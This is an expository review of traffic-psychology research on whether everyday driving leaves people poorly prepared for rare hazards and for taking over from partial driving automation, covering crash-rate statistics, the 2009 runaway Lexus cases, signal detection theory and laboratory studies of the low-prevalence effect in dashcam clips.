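# Rare Events and Driver Skill: Whether Routine Driving Leaves People Unprepared for Crashes and for Taking Over from Automation

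## What the claim says and how seldom drivers crash

Traffic psychologists and road-safety researchers study how drivers respond to hazards, especially kinds they have rarely or never met. A *hazard* is a situation on the road in which a driver must respond promptly to avoid a collision. Drivers spend nearly all their time in ordinary traffic. A common claim is that this routine shapes what they look for and how they react, so that they cope well with common conditions and badly with uncommon ones. The claim matters more now that some cars steer and control their own speed in ordinary traffic but rely on a person to take over when something goes wrong.

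In August 2009 two drivers in San Diego County faced the same rare emergency in the same car, a few days apart. Hill (2009), a sergeant in the county sheriff's department, described both events in a narrative sent to federal investigators. The car was a Lexus ES 350 that a dealership lent to customers, and it had a rubber floor mat from a larger Lexus model. The first driver, an ordinary customer, was joining a freeway. He accelerated briskly to get ahead of a truck, then lifted his foot, but the pedal had caught under the mat and the car kept accelerating to 80 or 85 mph. He braked hard and steadily. He also pressed the ignition button a few times, which had no effect because he did not know he had to hold it down for three seconds while the car was in gear. Once he had slowed to 25 or 30 mph on the shoulder, he shifted into neutral, stopped, and worked the pedal free.

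Later that week the dealership lent the car to Mark Saylor, an off-duty California Highway Patrol officer. Witnesses saw it moving slowly along a freeway shoulder with its emergency flashers on, and within about a minute saw it pass them at 80 to 100 mph or more. A passenger called emergency services to report a stuck accelerator. At the end of the freeway the car hit another vehicle and then an embankment, killing Saylor and three relatives. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Toyota’s runaway-car worries may not stop at floor mats*, Saylor had served for 19 years and was trained in emergency and high-speed driving.

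The customer stopped the car and Saylor, the trained officer, did not. This is only weak evidence against a simple version of the claim, because the investigators thought the brakes had most likely failed after long, heavy use, and that the customer's earlier braking might already have damaged them. They concluded that events were beyond Saylor's control. The customer's use of the ignition button is more instructive. He kept giving it the short press that works every day, when only a long press would have helped.

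### Four propositions

The claim that routine driving leaves people unprepared contains at least four propositions:

1. Routine driving fits drivers' expectations to common conditions. They look where hazards usually appear and assume that other people will do what they usually do.
2. Performance falls when events are rare. Drivers miss more of them, respond later, or choose a worse response.
3. More ordinary driving does not repair the weakness, though suitable training might.
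4. A person supervising automation is worse placed still than a person driving.

Evidence for one of these often doesn't support the next. Drivers' expectations could fit common conditions closely and do little harm, since an expectation that is nearly always right also speeds up the response to everyday hazards. Performance could fall as events become rarer for reasons unrelated to driving experience. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, link missed road hazards to observers' general tendency to miss targets that seldom appear. A training course might also fail because the course itself was poor.

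The claim about training starts from the fact that people learning to drive are unlikely to see even one crash, the event they are supposed to avoid. *A thousand years of crash experience in three hours*, a trial of a course built on crash videos, takes this as its premise.

### Kinds of event and kinds of failure

"Rare event" covers situations that make very different demands. A car ahead that brakes hard is familiar but unexpected. Every driver has seen brake lights and knows how to respond, so only the timing is a surprise. A car coming the wrong way down a motorway is rare but recognisable. Few drivers have met one, but anyone who sees it clearly understands it. The difficulty is believing it soon enough and choosing where to go. Researchers can count these events when they end in fatal crashes. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2026) used the violations and driver factors recorded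 in the federal file of fatal crashes to identify wrong-way crashes on Interstates, other major roads and their ramps. A trapped accelerator pedal is closer to a novel event, one that the driver can't readily interpret or respond to.

These categories depend on the driver's history as much as on the event. In February 2021, six people died and 36 others went to hospital after vehicles crashed on an icy, elevated stretch of toll lanes in Fort Worth, Texas. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, blamed speeding and poor monitoring of the ice in *Deficient Monitoring of Icy Roads, Speeding, Leads to I-35W Multi-Vehicle Crash* (2023). A regular commuter knew the road but not its icy condition, while a driver from Minnesota might have been used to ice but new to the road.

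Explaining why a driver failed requires the same care. Suppose a woman has driven past a farm gate every morning for ten years and one day hits a tractor coming out of it. There are at least four possible explanations.

She may have *habituated*, meaning that her response to the gate weakened because she had passed it thousands of times and nothing happened. If so, she should do worse at this gate than at a similar one on an unfamiliar road, and a newcomer might do better than she does. The remedy is to change the cue, for instance with a sign that lights up only when a tractor is waiting.

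She may instead have lacked practice. In that case, she saw the tractor in good time but braked or swerved badly because she had never braked at full force or swerved at speed. A driver with this problem will fail on any road, even after a warning, and only practising the manoeuvre would help.

Inattention is a simpler explanation. The driver was looking at her phone and would have missed a common hazard just as easily. If so, her failures should depend on where she is looking at the time, however rare the event, and the sensible measures are those that reduce distraction.

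A driver may also have once had the skill and lost it. In that case, her performance should decline with time since she last used the skill, and she needs refresher practice. A single test cannot distinguish her from a driver who never had enough practice to learn the skill, because both perform badly. The distinction matters for automation, which could erode skills that its users once had.

Several of these can be true of one crash. A study that finds slow responses to a surprise has therefore not yet found habituation.

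### How often drivers crash

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, publishes the official American figures. Its *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) gives 6.18 million police-reported crashes over 3,294 billion vehicle miles, or one every 533,000 miles. There were 36,297 fatal crashes, about one per 91 million miles, and 39,254 deaths, or 1.19 per 100 million miles.

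The death rate is falling. NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026) puts it at 1.10 for 2025, and NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) puts it at 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026. The National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* gives a higher figure, 1.12, for the first half of 2026, but the two series are not directly comparable. The Council, a non-profit, counts deaths up to a year after the crash and includes deaths off public roads, while NHTSA counts only deaths within 30 days of a crash on a public road.

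Most crashes involve more than one vehicle, so the number of crashes understates a driver's chance of being in one. The National Safety Council lists 241 million licensed drivers and gives two figures for the number of drivers involved in crashes in 2024, one from NHTSA's data and one from its own broader estimate. Dividing the number of licensed drivers by either figure gives the average number of years between a driver's crashes.

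| Type of crash, 2024 | Drivers involved | Miles driven per involvement | Years per licensed driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any, including unreported | 23.3 million | 141,000 | 10 |
| Police-reported | 10.9 million | 301,000 | 22 |
| Police-reported, with non-fatal injury | 3.07 million | 1.07 million | 78 |
| Fatal to someone | 55,620 | 59 million | 4,300 |

The top row matches a rule of thumb from Mark Horswill, a psychologist who studies hazard perception, that the typical driver crashes once a decade (University of Queensland, *Online driving course delivers real life safety results*, 2020).

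The gap between the top two rows comes from under-reporting, and its size is uncertain. Blincoe, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)*, estimated that there were 14.2 million crashes in 2019 and that 53% of them never reached police records. The unreported share was about 60% for crashes that only damaged property and 32% for those that caused injury. They assumed that police recorded every fatal crash and every critical injury. Some drivers do not call the police, and in other cases the police decline to file a report because the damage falls below a threshold. That threshold ranges from $300 in Arizona to $3,000 in Hawaii and Vermont, while in Pennsylvania the test is whether a vehicle needed towing.

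Crash estimates also depend on the method used. In a telephone survey that NHTSA completed in 2010, about 30% of crashes were unreported, compared with 47% in a similar survey in 1981. Blincoe and colleagues relied on insurance records, which contained many more damage claims than surveys had suggested. Rates for deaths are therefore reliable, but any rate for "all crashes" could be far off.

### What one crash a decade implies

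If crashes happen independently at a constant average rate λ, the chance that a driver has none in t years is e^(−λt). At one crash per decade, λ is 0.1 a year, and the chance of none in ten years is e^(−1), about 37%. About 2% of drivers would go forty years without a crash.

Drivers are much less likely to have any particular type of crash. If a type makes up one crash in twenty, its rate is 0.005 a year, the expected number in forty years is 0.2, and the chance of never having one is e^(−0.2), about 82%. A driver would need about 139 years of driving for an even chance of having one. What a driver learns from the first such crash can only help in a second, and the chance of two or more in forty years is under 2%. Some types are rarer still. NTSB's *Selected Issues in Passenger Vehicle Tire Safety* (2015) reports about 33,000 tyre-related crashes a year. That is roughly one in 190 of the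 2024 total of police-reported crashes, and at that share about 98% of drivers would never have one in forty years.

The model is crude because it ignores differences in how far, where and how well people drive, and these differences raise the share who never crash. If half of all drivers average 0.05 crashes a year and half average 0.15, the overall average is still one per decade, but 41% have no crash in ten years instead of 37%. The choice of which crashes to count matters more, since the figure is about 64% when only police-reported crashes are included.

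A larger reservation is that the calculation counts crashes, while the claim is about emergencies. A driver who brakes in time for a car pulling out has practised responding to a hazard but doesn't appear in these statistics, so experience of hazards must be more common than experience of crashes. Drivers also learn nothing from some crashes. The man whose vehicle the Lexus struck in 2009, for example, was turning left on a green light and never saw it coming.

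### The comparison with machine learning

People who build automated cars call unfamiliar situations *out-of-distribution*, a term that may seem to fit drivers too. In machine learning, a distribution describes which cases occur and how often. Engineers adjust a model until its average error over a large sample of cases is low, and each type of case counts toward that average in proportion to its share of the sample. A type that makes up one in a million cases can add at most a millionth to the error rate, so a model can fail on it every time and still have a very low average error. The sample contains nothing like an out-of-distribution case, so a low average error doesn't guarantee that the model will handle one correctly, and the model may return a wrong answer with high confidence.

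Part of this comparison applies to human drivers. Ordinary traffic also makes up nearly all of a driver's own experience, so another thousand miles of commuting teaches almost nothing about wrong-way cars. A clean record is also poor evidence of how someone would handle one. The comparison also distinguishes two kinds of rare event. Most drivers have occasionally had the car ahead brake hard, but most have never had a pedal get trapped.

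The comparison between drivers and models also fails in other ways. Drivers learn from more than driving. They have heard of wrong-way drivers, seen films of crashes, and know from walking what it means when a large object comes towards them. They can also reason during the event if it lasts long enough, as the first Lexus driver did over several failed attempts, and they can slow down when a situation puzzles them, which is a good response to many things they have never seen. One frightening event can change a person's driving for years, whereas a single example usually changes a large model very little. Some emergencies leave too little time for any driver to respond or are physically impossible to escape, so failing in them is not evidence about the driver's past experience. For a driver, then, an out-of-distribution event is best defined as one unlike those covered by past experience,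 which does not imply that the driver must fail.

### Levels of automation

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels. At Level 0 the person does all the sustained driving, though the car may give warnings or brake in an emergency. Level 1 adds continuous help with either steering or speed. At Level 2, *supervised automation*, the car handles both, but the driver must watch the road throughout and intervene when needed, without waiting for a prompt. At Level 3, *conditional automation*, the car drives itself under set conditions and the person may stop watching the road, but must resume driving when the car issues a *takeover request*. Level 4 cars do not need a person to take over within their permitted area or conditions, and Level 5 cars would not need one to take over anywhere.

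The claim about supervising automation concerns Levels 2 and 3, where a person is still the fallback. That person's ability to respond depends partly on which situations the automation leaves to them and on the *time budget*, the time between a takeover request or automation failure and the moment a collision or the system's limit arrives. In an invented example, one in every thousand situations needing a response is unusual, and the automation handles 99% of the ordinary ones and half of the unusual ones. The person then faces about 1% as many situations as before, but nearly 5% of them are unusual, up from 0.1%. Whenever automation handles common situations better than rare ones, the supervisor gets less everyday practice and faces a higher proportion of unusual situations.

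## Theories of how routine driving shapes what drivers expect

Psychologists have at least four explanations of how ordinary driving could change a person's response to a rare hazard. Drivers may let their safety margins shrink, or act on estimates of risk that leave out the worst outcome. They may require more evidence before they respond. Ordinary traffic may also give them very strong expectations, which shape what they see on the road. These explanations can all be partly true, but they suggest different remedies. A remedy for shrunken margins, for example, may not correct a mistaken expectation.

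### Learning from uneventful trips

The oldest of the four theories is about motives more than perception. In *A model for the role of motivational factors in drivers' decision making*, Näätänen and Summala (1974) described a driver's choices as a competition between the wish to do something, such as overtake, and the risk the driver associates with doing it. They later called their account the zero-risk theory. According to *The zero-risk theory and overtaking decisions* (Summala and Näätänen), drivers generally pursue their aims in a way that lets them feel no risk of an accident. The threshold at which they feel fear shifts with experience. As driving becomes a habit, they end up keeping margins that are too short and making dangerous manoeuvres that don't feel dangerous.

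Fuller, in *Predicting what a driver will do*, proposed a similar account, the threat-avoidance model, in which drivers concentrate on avoiding unpleasant events and learn which cues precede them. In another paper, published in the conference volume *Traffic Safety Theory & Research Methods* by Hale, Stoop and colleagues (1988), Fuller explains how this learning goes wrong. A driver slows for a "roadworks ahead" sign still standing weeks after the contractors left, or stops at a junction and finds that she could have driven straight on. Each time she learns that the precaution was unnecessary, and the response weakens, which psychologists call *extinction*. Drivers can also be penalised for driving safely and rewarded for taking risks, because slowing down can be unpleasant when they are late and putting it off can be exciting.

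Extinction differs slightly from habituation. A driver who has habituated to a farm gate hardly reacts to it any more. After extinction, she may still notice the gate and know what it means, but she no longer slows down for it.

Rules that exist only for exceptional cases are especially likely to fall into disuse. Hale and Stoop, in the same volume, give the example of a level crossing where the red lights keep flashing after the barrier has risen. Drivers should wait, because a second train may be coming. But the lights nearly always go out a few moments later and a train very rarely comes, so people who ignore the rule come to no harm and it stops being followed. Hale and Stoop thought the only real solution was to keep the barrier down between trains, which removes the need for the rule.

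Both theories imply that drivers' safety margins should shrink as uneventful miles build up and widen again, at least for a time, after a frightening event. The theories explain why a driver is too close or too fast when a hazard appears, but they explain much less about what happens in the next two seconds.

Fuller himself came to doubt that drivers base their driving on estimates of risk. In *Control and affect*, he cites evidence that drivers prefer speeds below the point at which their own estimate of crash risk rises above zero, and that up to this point their feelings of risk are unrelated to the estimate. He proposes instead that drivers regulate how difficult the task is. This would limit how far safety margins shrink, because a gap small enough to make driving hard work is unpleasant even if no crash follows. But it offers little protection against a hazard that adds no difficulty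 until it appears. For example, a farm gate is as easy to pass at 60 mph as at 40 until a tractor comes out.

### Learning the odds by sampling

The threat-avoidance argument depends on drivers treating a long run without a crash as evidence that they won't crash. In experiments with gambles, people do something similar.

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) asked 100 students in Haifa to choose between pairs of gambles. Half read the odds. The other half saw two buttons, one for each gamble, and each press drew a random outcome from that gamble. They could press as often as they liked before choosing which gamble to play for real money.

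One of the six problems resembles a driver's choice between a small certain loss, such as the delay from slowing down, and a small chance of a large one. The students could lose 3 points for sure or take a 10% chance of losing 32. The sure loss was slightly better on average, and 64% of those who had read the odds chose it, compared with only 28% of those who had sampled. The samplers were not simply more willing to take risks, since only 12% of them chose a 2.5% chance of winning 32 points, compared with 64% of the readers. In both problems, the samplers chose as if the rare outcome counted for less than its true probability. Readers chose as if it counted for more, in line with prospect theory, the standard account of choices between gambles with stated odds.

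Hertwig and colleagues identified two causes. The first was that people took small samples, typically about 15 presses across both buttons. A small sample is more likely to underrepresent a rare event than to overrepresent it. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble in which an event has a 10% chance, they will see it twice on average, but about 392 will see it less often than that and about 323 will see it more often. In the experiment, 78% of those who sampled saw the rare event less often than its probability implied. In the problem about losses, all 12 students who had seen the large loss less often than expected chose to risk it, compared with 6 of the other 13.

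The second cause is recency. The later half of a student's draws predicted 75% of final choices, while the earlier half predicted only 59%. A rare event is unlikely to have happened recently, so even a driver with a long and representative history may give it too little weight.

Experience is even less likely to reveal a rare risk on the road. In an invented example, following more closely saves a little time on every trip and causes a collision once in 5,000 trips. A driver who makes 500 trips a year has about a 61% chance of going five years without such a collision. Most drivers with the habit would therefore save time on 2,500 trips without a collision, just as they would if the habit were harmless.

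Researchers disagree about why people who learn from experience underweight rare events. Critics attributed the whole effect to sampling error, meaning that people weighted what they saw correctly but had seen too little. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that sampling error doesn't explain all of it. For drivers, the answer matters mostly for choosing a remedy. Showing them crashes they haven't had might correct the problem if it comes only from a small sample, but it will help less if people also underweight rare events they have seen as often as those events actually occur.

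A bigger worry is how far these results have to be extrapolated to apply to driving. "Rare" in these experiments meant a probability of 20% or less, and the rarest event had a probability of 2.5%. Drivers face events thousands of times rarer, and they have also read and heard about crashes, so they never learn from experience alone. Hertwig and colleagues compare parents who read that a vaccine causes seizures in about one child in 14,000 with doctors who have vaccinated many children and seen hardly any harm. A learner fresh from a safety lecture is more like the parents, and someone who has driven for twenty years without a crash is more like the doctors. This is only an analogy, but it suggests why the two drivers might disagree about a safe following distance.

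### How much evidence to require

Drivers choose a following distance before anything has happened. A driver who glimpses a shape at the roadside must instead decide whether it is a hazard. Signal detection theory treats this as a decision under noise.

In the theory, each glimpse gives the observer a certain amount of evidence for a hazard. Scenes with hazards produce more evidence on average than scenes without them, but the two ranges overlap. If both follow bell curves of equal spread, the *sensitivity*, d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. The *response criterion*, c, is the point above which the observer says "hazard", measured from midway between the centres. Researchers calculate both from an observer's answers, as Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) do in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*:

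d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a normal curve. The two measures distinguish between an observer who can't tell hazards from harmless scenes and one who can but is reluctant to report a hazard.

The theory also gives the best place for the criterion. To keep the average cost of mistakes as low as possible, the observer should say "hazard" only when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a hazard as from a harmless scene, where

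β = [P(no hazard) / P(hazard)] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

and each cost is the difference between the wrong answer and the right one. With the centres of the curves at −d′/2 and +d′/2, the likelihood ratio at a point x works out as e^(d′x). Setting this equal to β and taking logarithms gives the optimal criterion:

c = ln β / d′

If 4% of scenes contain a hazard, misses and false alarms count equally, and d′ is 2.4, the odds against a hazard are 96 to 4, so the optimal β is 24, ln β is 3.18, and c is 1.32. An observer with this criterion misses 55% of hazards. In 500 scenes with 20 hazards, she makes about 11 misses and 3 false alarms, or 14 mistakes in all. With a neutral criterion of zero, she would make 2 misses but 55 false alarms.

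The weak point of this example is its assumption that a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. If a miss is 24 times as bad, the second bracket becomes 1/24, which exactly cancels the effect of rarity. β then falls to 1, and the best criterion returns to zero because ln 1 is zero. The following optima all assume a d′ of 2.4.

| Scenes with a hazard | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | β | Best c | Hazards missed | False alarms |
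|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 4% | 1 | 24 | 1.32 | 55% | 0.6% |
| 4% | 24 | 1 | 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 4% | 100 | 0.24 | −0.59 | 4% | 27% |
| 1% | 1 | 99 | 1.91 | 76% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 24 | 4.1 | 0.59 | 27% | 4% |

It is hard to know which row a real driver belongs in. Hazards appear in far fewer than 1% of glimpses, which raises the best criterion, but a missed hazard can kill, which lowers it. A driver who misses something in one glimpse usually gets another look a fraction of a second later, so most single misses do little harm. The harm from a false alarm depends on the response. Lifting a foot off the accelerator is almost harmless, while an emergency stop on a motorway can cause a crash. A sensible driver would therefore have a low criterion for easing off and a high one for braking hard.

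If rare hazards are also hard to recognise, so that d′ drops to 1.5 at 4% hazards and equal costs, the formula's best criterion rises to 2.12. The ideal observer then misses 91% of hazards, because weak evidence rarely outweighs the strong odds against a hazard. Rarity should therefore impair detection most for hazards that drivers find difficult to tell from ordinary scenes.

The formula does not explain how people arrive at a criterion. Kosovicheva and colleagues found that volunteers raised theirs when hazards were rare, but at 4% prevalence it averaged 0.99, below the optimum if misses and false alarms are equally bad. The researchers suggest that drivers supply much of their own feedback. Many mistakes on the road will be false alarms, after which the driver thinks there was no need to brake, and enough of these could make the driver less likely to respond to a real hazard. This is close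 to Fuller's story about the abandoned roadworks sign, but here the lesson affects how drivers interpret a scene.

### Acting on violated expectations

Signal detection theory reduces a driver's expectations to one number, the probability of a hazard. *Great expectations* (Engström, Bärgman and colleagues, 2017) gives them much more structure by applying predictive processing, a general theory from neuroscience. In this theory, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and tries to reduce the mismatch, or *prediction error*, either by revising the prediction or by having the person act to make it come true.

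In the proposal's simplest example, a driver follows another car on an otherwise empty highway and expects its image to stay the same size. If the car slows, its image expands. This expansion, called looming, is a prediction error. She can accept that the gap is closing, brake until it stops closing, or do both. The proposal is unusual in claiming that drivers respond to unexpected looming rather than to looming itself. Drivers also make predictions at several levels. For example, knowing that the car ahead will probably slow for a junction changes what the driver expects to see from moment to moment.

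Predictions come with a degree of confidence, known in the theory as *precision*, and an error counts for more when the prediction was confident. Confidence comes from repetition, as a learner gradually adjusts her internal model of the road until it captures the regularities she meets often and consistently. Experienced drivers, for example, keep their lane fluently, and a demanding mental task doesn't usually make them worse at it. In a new situation the model still generates predictions, but they may be far off.

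This seems to support the claim that routine leaves drivers unprepared, but the theory also gives a reason to doubt it. If errors count for more when they contradict a confident prediction, a driver with thousands of hours on ordinary roads should notice very quickly that something is wrong, but then have difficulty working out what it is.

Hale and Stoop describe an incident that shows how this can fail. An Englishman living in the Netherlands left some English friends late one evening. His car was parked on the left of a one-way street, so he set off on the left and stayed there after turning into a wider, two-way street. When a car came towards him, he noticed it at once. He flashed his lights, pulled over to the left-hand kerb and concluded that the other driver was drunk and going the wrong way down a one-way street. He realised his own mistake only after the car had passed. He had kept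 to his wrong explanation through at least 15 seconds of contrary evidence because it accounted for what he saw. Engström and colleagues imagine a similar case in which a driver goes straight on from a right-turn-only lane, hears other drivers' horns, and correctly infers that he is in the wrong lane.

A weakness of predictive processing is that it can explain both fast and slow responses. Researchers can attribute a fast response to a large error against a confident prediction, and a slow one to a prediction so confident that the driver discounted the error. To make the theory testable, they need to establish what a driver expects before the event. Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström (2023) apply computational models of surprise to real traffic in *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* and stress that surprise depends on the observer's own beliefs.

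### From well fitted to unprepared

All four accounts support the idea that routine driving fits people's expectations to common conditions. Concluding that it leaves them unprepared requires a further premise, which is doubtful in several cases.

The observer who misses 55% of hazards at a criterion of 1.32 has not lost any ability. She is making as few mistakes as her eyesight and the odds allow. To call her criterion a defect, one has to show that she is ignoring how serious a miss is or has the odds wrong. She could easily misjudge the odds when conditions change. A criterion that suits an empty motorway is too high for the street outside a school, so it matters how quickly she lowers it. A high miss rate is still dangerous, but it can't by itself show that experience has damaged her ability, because performance on rare hazards can fall a long way without anything having gone wrong in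 the driver.

Much of what drivers practise every day also works in events they have never faced. A two-second gap gives a driver the same time to react whether the car ahead brakes for a dog or for furniture falling off a lorry. Checking a mirror before a manoeuvre is useful in almost any emergency that leaves time for it. Engström et al. (2024) observe that human drivers manage uncertainty well most of the time, even in complicated traffic.

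Groeger and Brown, in a paper for the 1988 volume, draw on a theory in which people learn a skill by adding specific rules to general ones, which they keep. When no specific rule fits a situation, an expert falls back on the general rules and may perform like a novice. If this is right, an experienced driver in a novel emergency can still respond but loses much of the advantage of experience. They suggest that experts protect themselves by repeatedly recreating standard conditions, which would also leave them with too little practice in using the general rules.

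Sometimes the familiar response is wrong. Fuller gives the example of ice, where a driver who brakes as she would on a dry road may not slow effectively. The first driver of the runaway Lexus had the same trouble with the ignition button. He avoided a crash because he had time to try other things. Hale and Stoop list time among the conditions for recovering control, because a person with no suitable rule has to concentrate to work out a new one. So a driver's chances in an unfamiliar event should depend less on how rare the event is than on whether the usual response still works and, if it doesn't, how long there is to find another.

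Some evidence suggests that the breadth of a driver's experience matters. Virginia Tech's *New study* (2025) followed teenagers through nearly 110,000 miles of driving on learner's permits and 380,000 miles of independent driving. Those who had practised more in diverse conditions, such as at night and on unfamiliar roads, had fewer crashes once they drove alone. The National Academies, which funded the research, conclude that such practice will help teenagers handle unfamiliar situations. The crash result does not fully support that conclusion, because the crashes were not specifically in unfamiliar situations, and parents who arrange varied practice may differ from other parents in ways that also prevent crashes. Still, the result is some evidence that skills carry over from one kind of road to another.

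### Findings that would separate the accounts

The motivational theories are the easiest to test separately, because they concern what drivers do before any hazard is visible. If they are right, speeds should rise and gaps should shrink over months of uneventful driving on the same roads, and a scare should reverse the change. If experienced and inexperienced drivers instead approach a blind junction at the same speed and differ only once a car pulls out, shrinking margins can't explain the difference.

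Researchers could test the sampling account by giving two groups the same number of hazards over a long session, early for one group and late for the other. If people rely on recent samples, the group that met the hazards early should respond less readily, whereas an ideal observer who knows the overall rate should respond the same way in either case. Researchers could also tell people the true odds at the outset, which should remove the effect if not knowing the odds is its only cause.

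In signal detection theory, it is important to measure whether rarity changes the criterion, which is how much evidence observers need before they report a hazard, or d′, which is how well they can distinguish hazards from harmless events. If rarity raises only the criterion, observers can still see the hazards, and a larger penalty for misses should lower the criterion again. If people know the penalty and still don't adjust, that weakens the claim that their behaviour is rational. A fall in d′ would be a more serious problem, because incentives can't restore information that the observer failed to pick up.

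Testing predictive processing requires experiments that change the context while holding frequency and physical events constant. A car ahead might brake equally hard and equally often in two conditions, one with a queue visible beyond it and the other on an open road. If the theory is right, drivers should respond later on the open road. Signal detection theory can also explain that result, by treating the queue as a change in the odds, so a difference in timing alone would not distinguish the two theories. Drivers' explanations of the event would be more informative. A high criterion makes a driver wait for more evidence, whereas a confident false prediction can make him respond promptly to the wrong situation, as the Englishman did when he pulled over to the left.

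## Laboratory tests of whether people miss rare hazards

In a laboratory, researchers can vary only how often a hazard appears, to test whether rarity alone makes people miss things and whether it acts on the response criterion or on sensitivity. The method comes from research on visual search. In an artificial baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people's miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Psychologists call this increase in misses the *low-prevalence effect*.

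Professionals also miss more when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 normal ones to the ordinary workload of 14 hospital radiologists over nine months, so that only about 1% of all the mammograms showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. In that session, all six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic. The two settings differed in more than prevalence, but the radiologists had, if anything, more reason to be careful in the clinic, where they thought they were reading real patients' scans.

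People miss more targets when targets are rare, partly because they demand more evidence before reporting one. They also examine fewer objects in each image, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. Drivers can't finish with a scene early and move on to the next, so it was not obvious that the effect would also occur in traffic.

### Rare hazards in dashcam clips

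Kosovicheva and colleagues tested this with 333-millisecond clips of real dashcam footage. Clips with hazards ended just before the filming driver visibly reacted, so the driver's braking or swerving could not reveal the answer. The hazards included braking cars, pedestrians and animals. After each clip, viewers pressed one key for "hazard" or another for "no hazard" and immediately saw whether they were correct.

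Sixteen licensed drivers aged 20 to 35 watched clips online in two sessions on different days. Hazards appeared in 220 of 440 clips in one session and in 20 of 500 in the other. The researchers told the drivers beforehand whether hazards would be frequent or rare, but gave no figures.

The viewers missed 18.2% of hazards when half the clips contained one and 39.7% when only 4% did. Their false alarm rate fell from 8.6% to 1.4%. Rarity made the viewers more reluctant to say "hazard", raising their average criterion from 0.24 to 0.99. It did not make them worse at telling hazards from harmless scenes, which d′ measures. The average d′ was 2.31 when hazards were common and 2.53 when they were rare, a difference that was not statistically significant.

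This reluctance helped them do well on the task. In the session with rare hazards, the average viewer made about 8 misses and 7 false alarms in 500 clips. That is 15 mistakes, compared with 14 for the ideal observer in the earlier example. If viewers had kept the miss and false-alarm rates of the other session, they would have made about 4 misses and 41 false alarms, or about 45 mistakes.

Another experiment, with 32 new viewers, compared sessions in which 10% and 1% of clips contained a hazard. Viewers missed 36.6% of hazards in the 10% session and 56.9% in the 1% session. The second average is imprecise because the 1% session had only five hazards, so each miss raised a viewer's miss rate by 20 percentage points. The table compares the results of both experiments with the miss rates of an ideal observer who has a d′ of 2.4 and treats misses and false alarms as equally bad.

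| Clips with a hazard | Hazards that viewers missed | Hazards that an ideal observer would miss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18.2% | 12% |
| 10% | 36.6% | 39% |
| 4% | 39.7% | 55% |
| 1% | 56.9% | 76% |

Viewers adjusted to how common hazards were, but not enough. They missed too many hazards when hazards were common and, on these assumptions, too few when hazards were rare.

Viewers treating one kind of error as worse than the other doesn't explain this. Since β = e^(c × d′), the measured criterion shows how viewers in effect weighed misses against false alarms. At 4% prevalence β is about 12, half the 24 expected if both errors were equally bad, as if a miss were twice as bad as a false alarm. At 50% it is 1.7 instead of 1, as if a false alarm were worse. The same people are unlikely to have held both views, so they probably adjusted only partly to the odds.

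Treating misses and false alarms as equally bad is a fair benchmark for this experiment, because the viewers received a flat fee and the same kind of message after either mistake. The experiment did not test whether people keep a similar criterion when misses are much worse than false alarms, as they are on a road.

Someone who has pressed "no hazard" 30 times in a row may press it again out of habit and realise the mistake a moment later. To test whether this explained the missed hazards, Kosovicheva and colleagues let 16 new viewers change each answer before seeing whether it was right. These viewers still missed 34.1% of rare hazards and 18.0% of common ones, so such mistakes can't explain most of the effect.

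In the experiment with 10% and 1% prevalence, half the viewers read a warning that people often miss rare events and that they should look carefully for them. Their results did not differ significantly from those of the other half. With only 16 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but the warning clearly did not remove the effect.

### The part played by feedback

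The result depends heavily on the feedback viewers get after each answer. When Kosovicheva and colleagues repeated the original comparison without the "correct" and "incorrect" messages, 16 new viewers missed 26.6% of rare hazards and 23.6% of common ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Another 16 viewers, who received a message only when they missed a hazard, missed 25.6% of rare hazards and 16.1% of common ones, so the effect returned but was smaller than in the original comparison.

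Full feedback could raise the criterion by correcting false alarms. Someone who judges the 500 clips by the standard that suited frequent hazards will answer "hazard" about 58 times and be wrong about 41 of those times. After enough corrections, she becomes stricter. Viewers without these messages had little to show them that most of their alarms were false, although they saw their overall percentage score every 60 clips.

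Without feedback, rarity can also make people more willing to report a target. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of how people check identity documents, describes an experiment by Levari and colleagues in which people judged whether coloured dots were blue or purple. As blue dots became rarer, people began to call some of the purple ones blue. This widening of a category as its members become scarce is called *prevalence-induced concept change*. A driver who behaved like this would start to treat a parked van as a threat on quiet roads. There is little evidence that the effect occurs outside simple displays. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online experiment with images of skin lesions, rarity made people less willing to report a target when they received feedback. Without feedback, the effect reversed slightly, but the reversal was not statistically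 significant.

Although drivers receive no message after each glance at the road, they notice many of their own false alarms. But if they overlook a cyclist who gives way, they may never learn of it. Feedback on false alarms alone would therefore be closer to driving than no feedback. It should also raise the criterion at least as much as full feedback does, since every correction would be a reason to respond less. Kosovicheva and colleagues tested the opposite arrangement, in which viewers were told only about their misses.

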